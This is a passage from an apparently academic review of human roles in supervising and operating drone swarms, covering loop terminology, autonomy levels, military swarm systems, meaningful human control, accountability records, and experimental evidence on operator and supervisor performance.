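One person can also be in several positions at once. Someone flying one of 40 drones under the branches is in the loop for that drone, in the hands-on sense. If the other 39 are free to act unless stopped, the same person is officially on the loop for them, but is probably out of the loop in practice because they are watching the branches. A person's position is therefore better defined for a particular decision than for the system as a whole.

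Al-Husseini and colleagues designed a simulated wildfire team in which a person works closely with drones without being in the loop for their decisions. Small drones watch the fire while a crewed helicopter drops water on it. The drones' planning software chooses where they should look, in one-minute steps, without asking the pilot. Other software recommends where to drop the water, and the pilot follows standard firefighting procedures to get there. The pilot works beside the drones, much like one of Scholtz's peers, but does not approve or direct their movements. The software also advises the pilot, which the loop terms do not describe.

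Treating loop position as a role can also hide the choice of how to bring a supervisor back into the loop. If a supervisor has lost track of the swarm, the system could ask them to approve the next few actions or give them one drone to fly. Approving the actions would show them several parts of the search, while flying would fix their attention on one drone.

### Four levels of swarm autonomy

Mi and Yang divided a swarm's autonomy into four levels: manual, human-oriented, machine-oriented and full. The ends of this scale match the loop terms fairly well. A person who controls a swarm manually is in the loop in the hands-on sense, and people are out of the loop by design when the swarm is fully autonomous.

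The approval sense of "in the loop" fits awkwardly even under manual control, because a drone that moves only when somebody pushes the stick never proposes an action for the operator to approve.

The middle levels are harder to match. Their names suggest that the person has the larger part at the human-oriented level and the swarm at the machine-oriented level, but that doesn't settle whether the swarm waits or acts when the person is silent. The forest drones could plan almost the whole search and still wait for a "yes" before each move, which would keep the person in the loop even though the machines did most of the work. Or the person could make all the important choices by drawing search areas, then leave the drones to search them without asking.

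Steane and colleagues cite research suggesting that people's roles are less well defined at intermediate levels of automation, where they are more likely to be expected to work with the system as partners. A description of such a system as "human-oriented" or "machine-oriented" would also need to list which actions require a person's approval and which a person can only veto.

A level of autonomy describes the swarm, so it doesn't show whether the operator is paying attention. A swarm at the machine-oriented level stays at that level whether or not the operator is watching the display.

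### Swarmer, Atlas and SwarmMaster

Public accounts of military swarms often emphasise how many drones one person controls, but they tend to be less clear about which decisions that person makes.

A small swarm used in Ukraine is one of the easier cases. *Autonomous swarms are the future of drone warfare*, an *Economist* article published in *The Straits Times* in March 2026, describes a system from the Ukrainian company Swarmer that reportedly had its first success in September 2025. One person controlled a scout and two bombers, using the scout to find a target that the bombers then attacked automatically.

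On this account, a person selects the target, so the system is close to what the US directive calls semi-autonomous. The person is in the loop for that choice but does not steer the bombers. It is less clear whether the bombers need a separate command before they attack, or whether the person can call them back. The swarm was very small. Swarmer told *The Economist* that it had since tested up to 25 drones, and a person choosing targets for that many might have much less time to examine each target.

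The same article is clearer about Pasika, a system from another Ukrainian company, Sine Engineering. Its drones find their own way to an area and circle there until they receive an instruction to strike targets that a person has identified.

With Nemyx, software from the American company Auterion, a person selects a target and the software carries out the attack. Auterion's head, Lorenz Meier, said that if one drone is lost, another automatically takes over its target. The person does not approve which drone attacks. This would still fit the directive's definition of semi-autonomous, as long as the drones attack only the selected target.

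China's Atlas is much harder to classify. SlashGear's *China's New Drone Swarm System Allegedly Controls Over 90 Aircraft* reports claims by the state broadcaster CCTV that one person can control up to 96 drones, launched from two vehicles carrying 48 each. In the broadcast, Atlas reportedly identified the command vehicle among three similar-looking targets and sent drones to hit it. SlashGear adds that everything known about the system comes from Chinese state media and state-linked experts, and that nobody has independently verified it.

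Even if all of this is true, the person's position remains unknown. They might have approved the choice of vehicle before the launch (in the loop), had a few seconds to cancel (on the loop), or had no say after starting the demonstration (out of the loop). The ratio of 96 drones to one person fits all three.

In *AI-Driven Swarm Control*, which promotes its SwarmMaster system, the French company Thales claims that many drones can operate with unparalleled autonomy while keeping a "human-in-the-loop". Thales demonstrated the technology in October 2024. By June 2026 it had begun flight trials of a version for a single operator, according to Aviation Week's *Thales Readies Drone Swarming System In Trials*.

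Thales describes the human's work mostly in terms of the mission. It says that people keep control of the mission at all times, and that the tactical leader concentrates on designing the manoeuvre and carrying it out successfully. It also describes the person as the guarantor of ethics and of compliance with military doctrine. That might involve approving each strike, but Thales does not specify which of the drones' actions need a person's approval. If the person only sets the mission and monitors it, Steane and colleagues, who work for Thales, would put that person on the loop.

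## Whether the boundaries between roles are strict

Steane and colleagues treat a move between "in the loop" and "on the loop" as a change of role. This is part of a broader argument that no strict boundaries separate operators, supervisors and peers. If the argument is right, a rescue team searching a forest could have one person at the console steer, supervise and help as needed, but if it is only partly right, the team may be giving that person three separate jobs.

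### From "fuzzy" to "seamless"

In 2003, Scholtz called the boundary between supervisor and operator fuzzy and said a supervisor could act as an operator if there was time.

In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) left out the condition about time. After describing the supervisor, operator and teammate, they called it obvious that "there is no strict boundary between different human roles". Their one example was a person who works with a robot as a teammate and takes a more supervisory role to change a plan or objective.

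Steane and colleagues reported this as an argument that people may "seamlessly transition" between the roles, depending on the task and its context. The example doesn't show that the change is seamless, and Hussein and Abbass report that people can take a long time to recover from an interruption. Barca, who cites Steane and colleagues, wrote only that people may have to move between on the loop and in the loop. That is a statement about what the work demands, and it doesn't show that people make the change well.

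The argument became bolder as it passed from paper to paper, but none of these writers tested it. It also runs together four claims:

- One person can hold several roles at once.
- One person can change role during a mission.
- Some actions fit two roles.
- Changing role is easy.

Each of these could be true without the others. In particular, how sharp a boundary is does not determine how hard it is to cross. Nobody can say exactly when a beginner becomes fluent in a language, yet getting there takes years. The boundary between driver and pedestrian is clear, but a driver can cross it by stepping out of the car.

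### Several roles at once

The argument that an operator can hold several roles at once assumes that a role is a set of permissions and duties, and that gaining one set does not cancel another. Both assumptions seem to hold in the forest search. A supervisor who takes over the drone that found the warm patch still has authority over the search plan, and can move the search to the other side of the lake if the hiker's sister calls again.

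But a role can also mean an activity. A head teacher who is teaching a class is still the head teacher, but does little to run the school during that hour. Similarly, someone flying a drone under the branches holds the post of supervisor but is hardly supervising. In this sense, a person can hold two roles at once only if they can do both kinds of work at the same time.

Some kinds of work combine well. *Warmth and Competence in the Swarm* describes an experiment in which each participant joined a simulated swarm as a team member and controlled one robot. They turned it with the arrow keys while it moved at the same speed as the others. Once their robot had found the target, or received its location from another robot, they could press a button to broadcast the location. A participant could therefore do an operator's work, turning the robot, and a peer's work, sharing the location, within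 a few seconds.

### Changing role

It is even easier to show that a person can change roles. This only requires that a role depends on what someone is doing or has permission to do, and that this can change during a mission. For example, the person at the forest console changes role by taking the control stick and changes back by letting go.

Cars with driver assistance are a familiar parallel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, discuss "dual-mode" vehicles such as Teslas with Autopilot, which a person sometimes drives and sometimes supervises. Driving and supervising are still two jobs, even though the same person does both from the same seat.

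One objection is that the roles of supervisor and operator are not vague just because one person can hold both, at once or in turn. A car's owner can also drive it, or lend it to a friend for the day, and owning and driving are still easy to tell apart.

The objection succeeds against these two claims, and it also undermines Hussein and Abbass's example. Their teammate becomes a supervisor in order to change the plan, which is where Scholtz's authority rule places the boundary. Because the example describes someone crossing a boundary, it cannot show that no boundary exists. Evidence that the boundaries are loose would have to come from actions that fit two roles.

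### Actions that fit two roles

Scholtz sorted the roles mainly by what a person may change, so an action that changed both a robot's movements and the mission's goals would fit two roles. With a single ground robot, the supervisor and operator roles usually don't overlap in this way, because changing the mission's goals and steering the robot are separate actions.

In a swarm, however, a command to one robot can spread to others, as it does from a leader to its followers. Kolling (2017) notes in the slides *human swarm interaction overview* that controlling a single robot may disturb the coordination of the rest. The same effect can be useful. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* (2026) describes a system in which a person moves a whole swarm by steering one helper robot, as a shepherd moves a flock with a dog.

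A simplified calculation shows how far an operator's action might spread. Suppose all 40 drones over the forest are flying in the same direction. The operator turns one of them by an angle $\theta$ and holds it there. Once a second, each of the other 39 sets its heading to the average heading of all the drones except itself, which means 38 drones like itself and the one under manual control. After $k$ seconds, those 39 drones have turned by:

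$$x_k = \theta\left[1 - \left(\frac{38}{39}\right)^k\right]$$

If the operator turns the drone by 40 degrees to look under some branches, the others will have turned by about 20 degrees after 27 seconds and 32 degrees after a minute. Given enough time, they would turn almost the full 40 degrees, so the operator redirects the search without intending to.

A small change to the rule almost removes the effect. Suppose each drone gives half the weight to the average and half to a direction assigned by the supervisor. The others then settle where

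$$x = \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{38x + \theta}{39}$$

which gives $x = \theta/40$, or one degree. Whether steering one drone also changes the search plan therefore depends on a number in the software, which the person holding the stick may never have seen.

One could object that the effects of a person's actions do not determine their role. A mechanic who fits a bad battery may ruin the mission but does not become its supervisor. By the same reasoning, an operator who accidentally redirects the search is still only an operator.

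This is a fair point about the names of the roles, but the authority rule still has a problem. If the rule forbids only deliberate changes to the plan, the operator has changed the plan without breaking the rule, even though nobody decided on the change. If it forbids any action that changes the plan, the operator can break it without knowing. Swarms make both outcomes more likely because people find it hard to predict what a swarm will do.

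Sometimes the operator does intend to move the whole group. *Mediating Human-Swarm Interactions Through a Robot Helper* reports that participants who tried the helper robot suggested letting people override its ready-made movements and steer it directly. The paper says this would be useful when the swarm splits or scatters unexpectedly. Someone who steers a robot to bring a scattered swarm back together is using an operator's method for what looks like a supervisor's purpose.

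### The authority rule as a sharp line

Another objection is that Scholtz's rule that only the supervisor may change the goals is itself a strict boundary. A person either has that authority or does not, even if the rest of the scheme is fuzzy.

This is right for explicit commands, and software could enforce it. The system could require the supervisor's login to redraw the search area, raise an area's priority or cancel the mission. Nobody else could then move the search from the lake to the ridge by redrawing the search area.

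A login cannot stop changes caused by steering. For those, the designers could make the other drones ignore any drone under manual control. That would prevent the turn in the calculation, but the drone would still have left its place in the search, and the others might have to avoid it. Alternatively, the software could estimate how an action would affect the whole search and warn the person if the effect was large, for example if the number of drones over the ridge was about to fall from twelve to seven. An operator could then ask the supervisor before going on. A person with both roles would have nobody to ask, but would at least know they were about to make a supervisor's decision.

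Roles can therefore be strictly separated by authority but not by action, because a team can decide who may change the plan even when it can't tell beforehand which actions will change it.

### Skills, information and the claim that changing is easy

The roles also require different skills and information. Somebody with excellent control of a stick may have little idea how to plan a search.

These differences are a good reason to train operators and supervisors separately, but they do not make the boundary between the roles strict. One person can learn both sets of skills, and a supervisor who starts flying is acting as an operator, even if they fly badly. Both roles also need some of the same information, such as where the trees are.

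A field comparison suggests that people can help robot teams both as supervisors and as operators, in Scholtz's terms. According to *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026), Robinson and colleagues compared search and rescue missions by fully autonomous robot teams with missions by teams that included people. People helped when they redirected robots to cover the ground better, which is close to a supervisor's work, and when they got robots through difficult terrain, which is an operator's work. At other times, their interventions were unnecessary or made things worse.

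The differences in skill and information count most heavily against the claim that changing role is easy. For the change to be easy, several things would have to be true:

- the person can do both jobs;
- the controls pass to them promptly and make clear what they now control;
- they can quickly learn what they need to know about the drone;
- when they return to the map, they can quickly work out what happened in the meantime.

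The definitions of the roles don't determine how easily a supervisor can take direct control of a drone and then return to supervising. A supervisor might check on a drone, move it three metres and return to the map with little trouble, but after four minutes of flying one under the trees, they might have lost track of the search. Experiments would have to measure how often each happens and how much it affects the search.

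### Responsibility as a reason for sharp lines

The best reason for strict boundaries is accountability, which has little to do with how people move between roles. If a drone injures a walker, somebody will ask who was responsible, and saying that the roles were fluid is a poor answer. A team therefore needs to know who is responsible for the search and for each drone, even if it can't assign every action to a single role.

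Much of the thinking on this comes from the debate on autonomous weapons, under the name "meaningful human control". The campaign group Article 36 first used the phrase in a 2013 report on British policy. Horowitz and Scharre (2015), in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems*, studied what its supporters said and how people use existing weapons, and concluded that it has three components:

- People make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon.
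- They have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that what they are doing is lawful.
- The weapon's design and testing, and the training of the people who use it, ensure effective control.

Horowitz and Scharre gave the example of a fighter pilot who has seconds to decide whether to fire at an aircraft too far away to see. The pilot relies entirely on sensors and computers, and computers then guide the missile. They still counted this as meaningful control despite the distance and automation, so a supervisor who never steers a vehicle manually could have it too.

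One worry behind the phrase is an "accountability gap". If an autonomous weapon malfunctions and strikes the wrong target, everyone involved may be able to say they did not choose it. Supporters also want people to keep moral responsibility for the use of force, and they fear that militaries under pressure will build weapons they cannot control safely.

Steane and colleagues adapted the three components to swarms. Their version requires people to have enough information about the consequences of their actions but no longer mentions lawfulness, and its last component keeps training but drops design and testing. Dropping these matters for a swarm because, if nobody has measured how far the other drones turn when someone steers one of them, training can't teach operators what to expect, and the burden falls on whoever is at the console.

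A change of role affects the components unevenly. When the supervisor takes over one drone, they learn much more about that drone but lose track of the other 39. They may gain meaningful control over the descent and lose some over the search. As with the loop terms, it makes more sense to ask about control over a particular decision than over the whole swarm.

The phrase "meaningful human control" is still disputed. According to an article in Just Security, people often consider it vague and impractical, and it does not specify who exercises the control, when, or within what limits. Barca calls meaningful human control over swarms a significant challenge.

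### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to make the idea precise. They argued that being in the loop is not enough, since a person in the loop might only press a button whenever a light comes on. They drew on philosophical work on free will, according to which people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. They extended this to processes that include machines and derived two conditions for meaningful human control.

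The first, tracking, requires the system to respond to the relevant facts and to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it. Tracking the facts means getting the answer right in a range of situations. The drones' software would report a person under the trees if someone were lying there, and would not if nobody were. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven gave the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf photographs, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf. Software trained on photographs of hikers on paths might similarly miss a hiker who had left the path.

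A system tracks people's reasons if its behaviour would change when those reasons changed. If the rescue party reached the hiker, people would no longer have a reason to fly the drones low through branches, and drones that kept doing so would fail the condition.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven required only that the reasons be human and relevant, without specifying whose they must be, and those of a designer or lawmaker may matter more than those of the person at the controls. This makes the condition difficult to apply when roles overlap. Suppose the operator steers a drone towards the lake to look at the warm patch, and the drones over the ridge follow, but the supervisor had an equally good reason for wanting them to stay. The drones have responded to a human reason, but nobody can judge whether they are under meaningful control until someone decides whose reason should govern which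 drones, as a boundary between roles does.

The other condition, tracing, requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to be able to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and that others may hold them responsible for those effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven described how this can fail when no one person meets both requirements. Programmers may know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

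Strict roles could produce the same gap in the forest. The operator knows that steering one drone pulls the others along, but doesn't feel responsible for the search plan. The supervisor feels responsible for the plan but has never flown a drone and doesn't know about the effect. A person who moves between the two roles might be the only one who both knows about the effect and feels responsible for the plan. Responsibility can therefore be a reason to let people change roles, as well as a reason to keep the roles separate.

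Tracing also applies when someone could not have acted better at the time. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible because they chose to drink and drive. A supervisor who misses an alert while flying one drone by hand may have had no chance of seeing it. Any responsibility they have goes back to when they took manual control, and depends on what they knew then about leaving the other drones unattended. If they had no colleague to hand the drone to, responsibility may go back further, to whoever decided that one person was enough.

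Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven added that responsibility depends partly on a person's position in a recognised system of duties. In aviation, for example, the pilot in command is responsible for the flight even when not handling the controls. But they doubted that assigning a duty is enough, because someone without the training to understand the system may be unable to fulfil that duty.

### When the nearest person takes the blame

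*Crisis Governance at the Joints* (Longo, 2026) applied these ideas to swarms in disaster response. The report was written for STEADFAST, a Dutch project that develops human-swarm teams for soldiers and emergency services. It reviews other people's research and presents its recommendations as working hypotheses.

Longo warned that the person nearest the system can become a "moral crumple zone", M. C. Elish's term for someone who takes the blame for failures that began elsewhere, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. A strict boundary between roles can make this worse if it gives someone a duty without the means to carry it out.

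Longo's answer was to match each person's responsibility to what they can do and have the authority to do. In an illustrative table, the engineers who design the display are responsible for showing uncertainty faithfully. The person at the controls is responsible for monitoring the swarm, interpreting its reports and deciding when to intervene. The mission commander sets the objectives and acceptable risks, and the organisation is responsible for training and for how it distributes roles. Longo also argued that people need not direct every drone's movement, as long as they control things like the mission's purpose, its limits and morally important classifications.

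The table assigns duties to roles, so it works best when a different person fills each role. In a small rescue team, one person may both set the objectives and decide when to intervene. That person has the duties of both roles and may be able to attend to only some of them at any moment.

### What to record when someone changes role

Suppose the supervisor takes over the drone by the lake at 16:10. At 16:11 another drone reports a warm patch on the ridge. By 16:12 several ridge drones have drifted towards the lake because they are reacting to the one under manual control. At 16:14 the supervisor sees that the patch by the lake is a deer and goes back to the map, where newer messages have pushed the ridge alert off the screen. The next morning a party on foot finds the hiker on the ridge, very cold and with a broken ankle.

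A simple log would accurately show an alert at 16:11, no response, and the name of the person on duty, but it would put the blame on that person without explaining what happened. Longo describes a similar problem in remote triage, where software sorts casualties by urgency. There, the log may show that someone approved a category, but not how uncertain the category was or what the person could have known.

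A better record would include at least the following.

| What to record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| When the role changed, and who or what started the change | Whether the supervisor chose to fly, a colleague asked them to, or the software prompted them |
| Any threshold that triggered the change, and who set it | Whether responsibility goes back to someone who was not there |
| Which drones the person took over, and who was in charge of the others and of the plan | Whether anybody had the duty to watch the ridge |
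| What the display showed, and what it hid | Whether the person could have seen the alert |
| The reason for the change, and the information available at the time | Whether the decision was sensible before anyone knew the outcome |
| How the other drones reacted | Whether flying one drone also changed the search |
| When the person gave back control, and what the display then told them | Whether they had a fair chance to catch up |

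Several of these items come from Longo, who recommends recording overrides and the reasons available at the time. Longo also asks what triggers a change in autonomy and who sets the threshold. The entries on the other drones and on who was in charge of the plan are included because an operator's action can spread through a swarm.

Longo also suggests that the display should show people their current role. At 16:10, the supervisor might have seen a message that they were flying one drone and that nobody was watching the other 39. This would make it harder to forget the other job, and the record could show that the person had seen the message.

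The record would also help to separate different kinds of failure. Longo distinguishes between people who were overloaded or lacked the competence, people who broke a rule they should have followed, and people who reasonably disagreed with the rule. The supervisor may have been unable to see the alert. Or they may have ignored a team rule against flying by hand unless someone else was watching the map. They may also have thought that the rule made no sense with one person on duty, in which case the team should probably discuss the rule first.

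Longo warns that data collected to support people, particularly measurements of fatigue or stress, can end up being used in decisions about promotion or fitness for the job. A supervisor who expects detailed records to be used this way might avoid taking over a drone even when the search needs it. The team should therefore agree beforehand who may read the records and for what purpose.

The drift towards the lake would still be hard to attribute to anyone. The record could show when each drone turned and which neighbours it was reacting to, but it would contain no decision to leave the ridge, because nobody made one. The inquiry would have to look at whoever set the drones to follow any drone under manual control, perhaps months before the search, and at whether anyone had told the supervisor about that setting.

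## How people perform as operators and as supervisors

Few experiments compare operators with supervisors, so there is little direct evidence for the common view that people do better at supervising a swarm than at steering parts of it. Some of the studies that researchers cite for this view compare something else. If the view is right, it was predictable that the supervisor who flew a drone by the lake would miss an alert on the ridge, and a rescue team should discourage its supervisor from taking direct control of a drone.

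### Where the claim comes from

Grosh and Goodrich (2020) write in *Multi-human Management of Robotic Swarms* that several studies seem to suggest strategic control of a swarm suits people better than fine-grained control. In Kolling's study, people using fine-grained control did consistently worse than autonomous robots. In Coppin's study, people tended to make a swarm worse at covering an area, but they were good at anticipating what intruders intended and significantly helped military drones intercept them. Brown's simulations suggested that people manage the state of a whole swarm better than they manage its individual members.

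A direct test would have the same people steer robots in some trials and set goals in others, with the same swarm and the same task. Coppin's study, as Grosh and Goodrich describe it, compares two tasks rather than two roles. Brown's study is closer to a direct test but uses simulations. Kolling's study has real participants and detailed scores, so the claim depends heavily on it.

Grosh and Goodrich built the claim into a simulation rather than testing it, and software played the human operators as well as the robots. Each operator could recommend a site to the robots, which ignored the suggestion about two-thirds of the time, and could once per mission make them abandon a choice.

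A supervisor might do better than an operator by managing more robots, getting a higher score from the same robots, or finding the work less demanding, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### Selecting robots and placing beacons

In *Towards Human Control of Robot Swarms*, Kolling, Nunnally and Lewis (2012) asked 32 people, mostly students at the University of Pittsburgh, to control simulated swarms of 50 to 200 robots. These were swarms in the strict sense, with only local sensing and communication. Kolling, Sycara and colleagues analysed the experiment more fully the following year in *Human-Swarm Interaction*.

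The task was a kind of foraging. People carrying information appeared at random places on a map, and robots collected the information when they came close enough. Each person started with between 1 and 50 units and lost half a unit per second while no robot was near. The robots had to relay what they collected to a base station, so the software prevented any movement that would break the chain of communication between them.

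Participants trained for 25 minutes and then did seven five-minute missions. The missions used five environments: open ground, two rooms, scattered obstacles, a structured layout with corridors, and a mixture of scattered and structured obstacles that participants had to explore without a map. Robots in larger swarms had shorter ranges and collected more slowly, so that every swarm had about the same overall capability.

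Each participant used one of two control methods. With selection control, they drew a box around some robots and gave them a behaviour, such as stopping, spreading out or moving to a point. Those robots stayed selected wherever they went. With beacon control, they placed virtual beacons that set the behaviour of any robot within range. Both methods offered the same seven behaviours.

With 100 robots, participants averaged 779 points with selection and 627 with beacons, while a simple autonomous swarm averaged 847. On the four maps with obstacles, the averages were 719 for selection, 590 for beacons and 695 for the autonomous swarm. For scale, 1,000 points meant collecting everything from about 40 people.

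### Worse than leaving the swarm alone

The 2013 paper adds comparisons with several autonomous swarms. In the most basic, the "idle" swarm, the robots moved at random and turned when something blocked them. Every mission started with the robots in this state, so its score is what a participant would have got by doing nothing. In a "seeking" swarm, the robots also headed for any person they detected. In a "cooperative" one, they spread out by keeping away from obstacles and each other, and a robot that detected someone called in its neighbours, up to a total of ten.

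This table gives the average share of the available information that 100 robots collected.

| Map | People, selection | People, beacons | Idle swarm | Seeking swarm | Cooperative swarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 49% | 38% | 64% | 68% | 75% |
| Two rooms | 38% | 33% | 44% | 49% | 51% |
| Scattered obstacles | 36% | 31% | 34% | 40% | 60% |
| Structured | 35% | 30% | 29% | 30% | 40% |
| Scattered and structured | 37% | 34% | 35% | 33% | 61% |

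On open ground, the average participant would have done better by not using the mouse, because random motion spreads the robots out quickly there. On the last three maps, participants' scores did not differ significantly from those of the idle swarm or the seeking swarm.

The participants' losses to the seeking and cooperative swarms are weaker evidence against human operators, because those swarms ran programs written for this exact task. Kolling and colleagues gave participants only general-purpose behaviours, since the designers of a real system cannot foresee every mission. To imitate the seeking swarm with beacons, a participant would have had to place, change and remove a beacon for each of the roughly 75 people who appeared, which is about 225 actions in 300 seconds, or one every 1.3 seconds. The simulated robots also recognised people without help, whereas deciding whether a warm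 patch is a person is a large part of the job at the forest console.

Both papers conclude that people adapt well to difficult surroundings. Between the open map and the structured one, the seeking swarm's share fell from 68% to 30%, while people using selection fell only from 49% to 35%. But people also started lower, so their share had less room to fall. The cooperative swarm beat them on every map, so better software also coped with obstacles.

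The 24-point lead that selection had over the simple autonomous swarm on maps with obstacles is also unreliable. Averaging the shares in the table over those four maps puts the seeking swarm slightly ahead, 38% to 36%. At most, the experiment supports the conclusion that people with a good control method roughly matched simple autonomy among obstacles.

### Larger swarms and more practice

People's scores fell as the swarm grew, by about 0.8 points per extra robot with selection and 1.5 with beacons. Going from 50 robots to 200 would lower scores by roughly 120 points with selection and 220 with beacons. The autonomous swarms did about equally well at every size, so people's scores probably fell because more robots are harder to instruct.

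Participants controlled larger swarms more coarsely, applying each command to more robots instead of giving more commands. When participants used selection, those who gave more commands tended to score higher. The correlation was 0.79 with 200 robots but only 0.11 with 50. There was no such pattern when they used beacons.

Kolling and colleagues conjectured in 2012 that beacons might scale better than selection once operators had enough training, because good results with beacons depended less on constant activity. The experiment included no operators with that much training. The 2013 paper instead concludes from the scores that selection scales better.

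Practice seemed to matter a great deal. Two people who had helped to design the interface also tried the missions. The one using selection collected 72% of the information on open ground, more than the seeking swarm's average. On the structured map with 100 robots, the same person collected 60%, while the best autonomous swarm averaged 42% and the ordinary participants 35%. These were single runs by people who already knew the system well, so the exact figures mean little. Still, the ordinary participants clearly had a lot left to learn after 25 minutes of training, and comparing novices with software is a poor guide to how a trained rescue worker would perform.

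### A contest without supervisors

The experiment compares participants commanding a swarm with a fully autonomous swarm, which has no supervisor. Where participants lost to the autonomous swarm, their commands added little or did harm, but this does not show that they would have scored higher by setting goals instead.

It is also hard to call the participants operators in Scholtz's sense. A command reached ten robots on average with selection and 30 with beacons. Sending ten robots to a point is less direct than flying one by hand, but more detailed than giving the swarm an area and a priority. The participants could not change the mission.

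The closest comparison of roles is between the two control methods, and people performed better with the more hands-on one. This is only weak evidence against the common claim, because the methods also differed in other ways. For example, a badly placed beacon keeps misdirecting robots until someone removes it. Grosh and Goodrich describe people as "consistently outperformed", but this overstates the difference in scores, since people came close to the simpler swarms on the harder maps.

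### One commander and a hundred vehicles

The best evidence about supervision outside a laboratory comes from OFFSET, the US military programme on swarms in cities. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) concluded that one person can. They studied the commanders of the 183-vehicle fleet, which had a central dispatcher and was only partly a swarm in the strict sense.

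The data come from the programme's last field exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. Two commanders, who had both helped to develop the system and had been on the team since 2017, took turns over 12 shifts. Because of rain, four of the shifts took place in a hotel conference room with simulated vehicles. On the main days in the field, a commander had 81 to 93 real vehicles, and the team added between 30 and 125 simulated ones at various times. A few shifts were much smaller. On one busy day, the commander deployed 74 different real vehicles in the first 35 minutes, and later, with simulated vehicles added, 103 different vehicles. The "100" in the title therefore includes simulated vehicles, and they were not all moving at once.

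The team estimated each commander's workload every five seconds. A chest strap measured heart rate, breathing and posture, a microphone recorded speech, and a meter measured noise. Software combined these measurements into an overall workload score. It had been trained on a different task, in which one person supervised a single simulated aircraft. The team counted a score of 60 or more as overload and 25 or less as underload.

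Of 12,181 usable estimates, 377 (3.1%) were in the overload range, or about 31 minutes in total at five seconds each. The longest unbroken spell of overload lasted 4 minutes and 15 seconds. None of the estimates were in the underload range, so these shifts showed no sign of the boredom that can dull a supervisor's attention, though a busy military exercise is an unlikely place to find it.

Some flaws in the workload estimates push them too high and others too low. Stress seems to have inflated the physical estimate, which reached 61 at the start of one shift, when the commander was doing little more than standing up. The commander's virtual-reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the team used an average from an existing model for the visual estimate. A fixed average misses sudden increases, such as when the display fills with vehicles, and watching the display was most of the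 job. The noise meter also malfunctioned in every shift, and the team replaced the bad readings with random values from a realistic range. The 3.1% is therefore only a rough indication that overload was occasional.

### What set off the peaks

One peak came on the day when distinguished visitors were watching and the team wanted as many vehicles moving as possible. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16% of the estimates were in the overload range, compared with 5% afterwards. The highest estimate of the exercise, 70.23, came while the commander was trying to work out which vehicles were still blocking each other over the launch area, and whether those flying back had finished their tasks or been disabled by simulated enemies.

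The longest period of overload came the next day, in strong winds, when the communications network kept failing. The commander was writing instructions and trying to issue them while the system malfunctioned. The team had by then switched to just 30 simulated vehicles.

The shift with the highest proportion of overload estimates, about 9%, took place in the hotel conference room with 26 simulated vehicles. The microphone data for that day were missing, so the figure is less reliable than most, but it fits the overall pattern that the number of vehicles was a poor guide to how hard the commander was working.

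Both commanders instead said that choosing individual vehicles for a task raised their workload. One felt "red lined" when this went on continuously. Normally the dispatcher chose the vehicles, but it would mix real and simulated ones, and launching a real drone by mistake could have endangered the safety crew. The commander therefore had to select vehicles in the launch area one at a time. One commander described this as tedious and error-prone, and said it left no attention for higher-level tasks. Getting a ground robot into exactly the right position to disable a target was another burden.

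Running a prepared mission plan, by contrast, took fairly little work, although one commander found the first moments nerve-racking because a single wrong signal could have serious consequences. So the same person, with the same fleet, found detailed work on single vehicles much more demanding than mission-level work. This is the OFFSET study's most direct support for the common claim, but it comes from two people's recollections and concerns effort rather than results.

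Communication problems also left the display out of date. At one stage the positions it showed were at least half a minute old, but the team kept assigning tasks. "We were flying blind," one commander said. A supervisor depends on the display for nearly everything, so a fault in it undermines supervision even when the vehicles are working.

### What success meant

Adams and colleagues write that the commanders successfully completed the missions, but they give no mission score, such as the share of targets found. They describe shifts in which the network failed for an hour and a half, many vehicles never launched, and some of the older drones fell out of the sky in the wind. None of this was the commanders' fault, but without a score, nobody can tell how well the missions went or whether a second commander would have improved them.

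As in RISE, the other OFFSET system, the commander had help. Other people changed batteries, watched for danger and revived vehicles after simulated attacks. A colleague sometimes told the commander which building to survey, so the commander did not always decide what the swarm should do.

Printed codes on the targets also made the commander's work easier. The vehicles' cameras could read them, so the commander rarely had to judge what a vehicle had found. Adams and colleagues expect that less reliable recognition, or live video, could raise the commander's workload. At the forest console, where the images are unclear and a mistake might lead to a death, judging what a vehicle has found could easily be the largest part of the job.

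In the last shift, the two commanders ran the fleet together, one on the west side of the site and the other on the east. Sensors monitored only the west commander, who had no overload and felt that the workload had fallen. The east commander felt that it had risen, because there was more talk in the room and it was necessary to work out whose command had caused something near the boundary. Splitting a swarm between two people may therefore shift some of the work to coordination.

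The two commanders' success shows that a highly trained person can do the job, but it is little evidence of how many people could. If only half of all trained commanders could do it, two chosen at random would still both succeed one time in four. These two had also spent years building the tools, so they were not a random sample.

The exercise also did not compare the commanders with people who steered the vehicles. In Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, Adams explains that the commanders picked plays and adjusted them, like a quarterback in American football, because no one person could drive so many vehicles individually. The common claim is plainly true in this limited sense. Whether a supervisor should sometimes take over a single vehicle remains an open question.

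### How much influence a person should have

A person can also have too much or too little influence over a swarm without changing role. Crandall, Anderson and colleagues (2017) studied this in *Human-Swarm Interaction as Shared Control*, using a simulated swarm modelled on honeybees looking for a new nest. Robots leave a central hub, explore, and return to advertise any site they find. They advertise better sites for longer, and once enough robots are visiting one site, the swarm moves there.

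A swarm of 100 robots ran without human help in ten environments, 30 times in each. In eight environments, most of the robots settled on the best site. In the other two, only 9% and 3% did, because an adequate site lay near the hub while the best was far away, near traps and obstacles. A person who knew about the distant site could have helped a great deal there.

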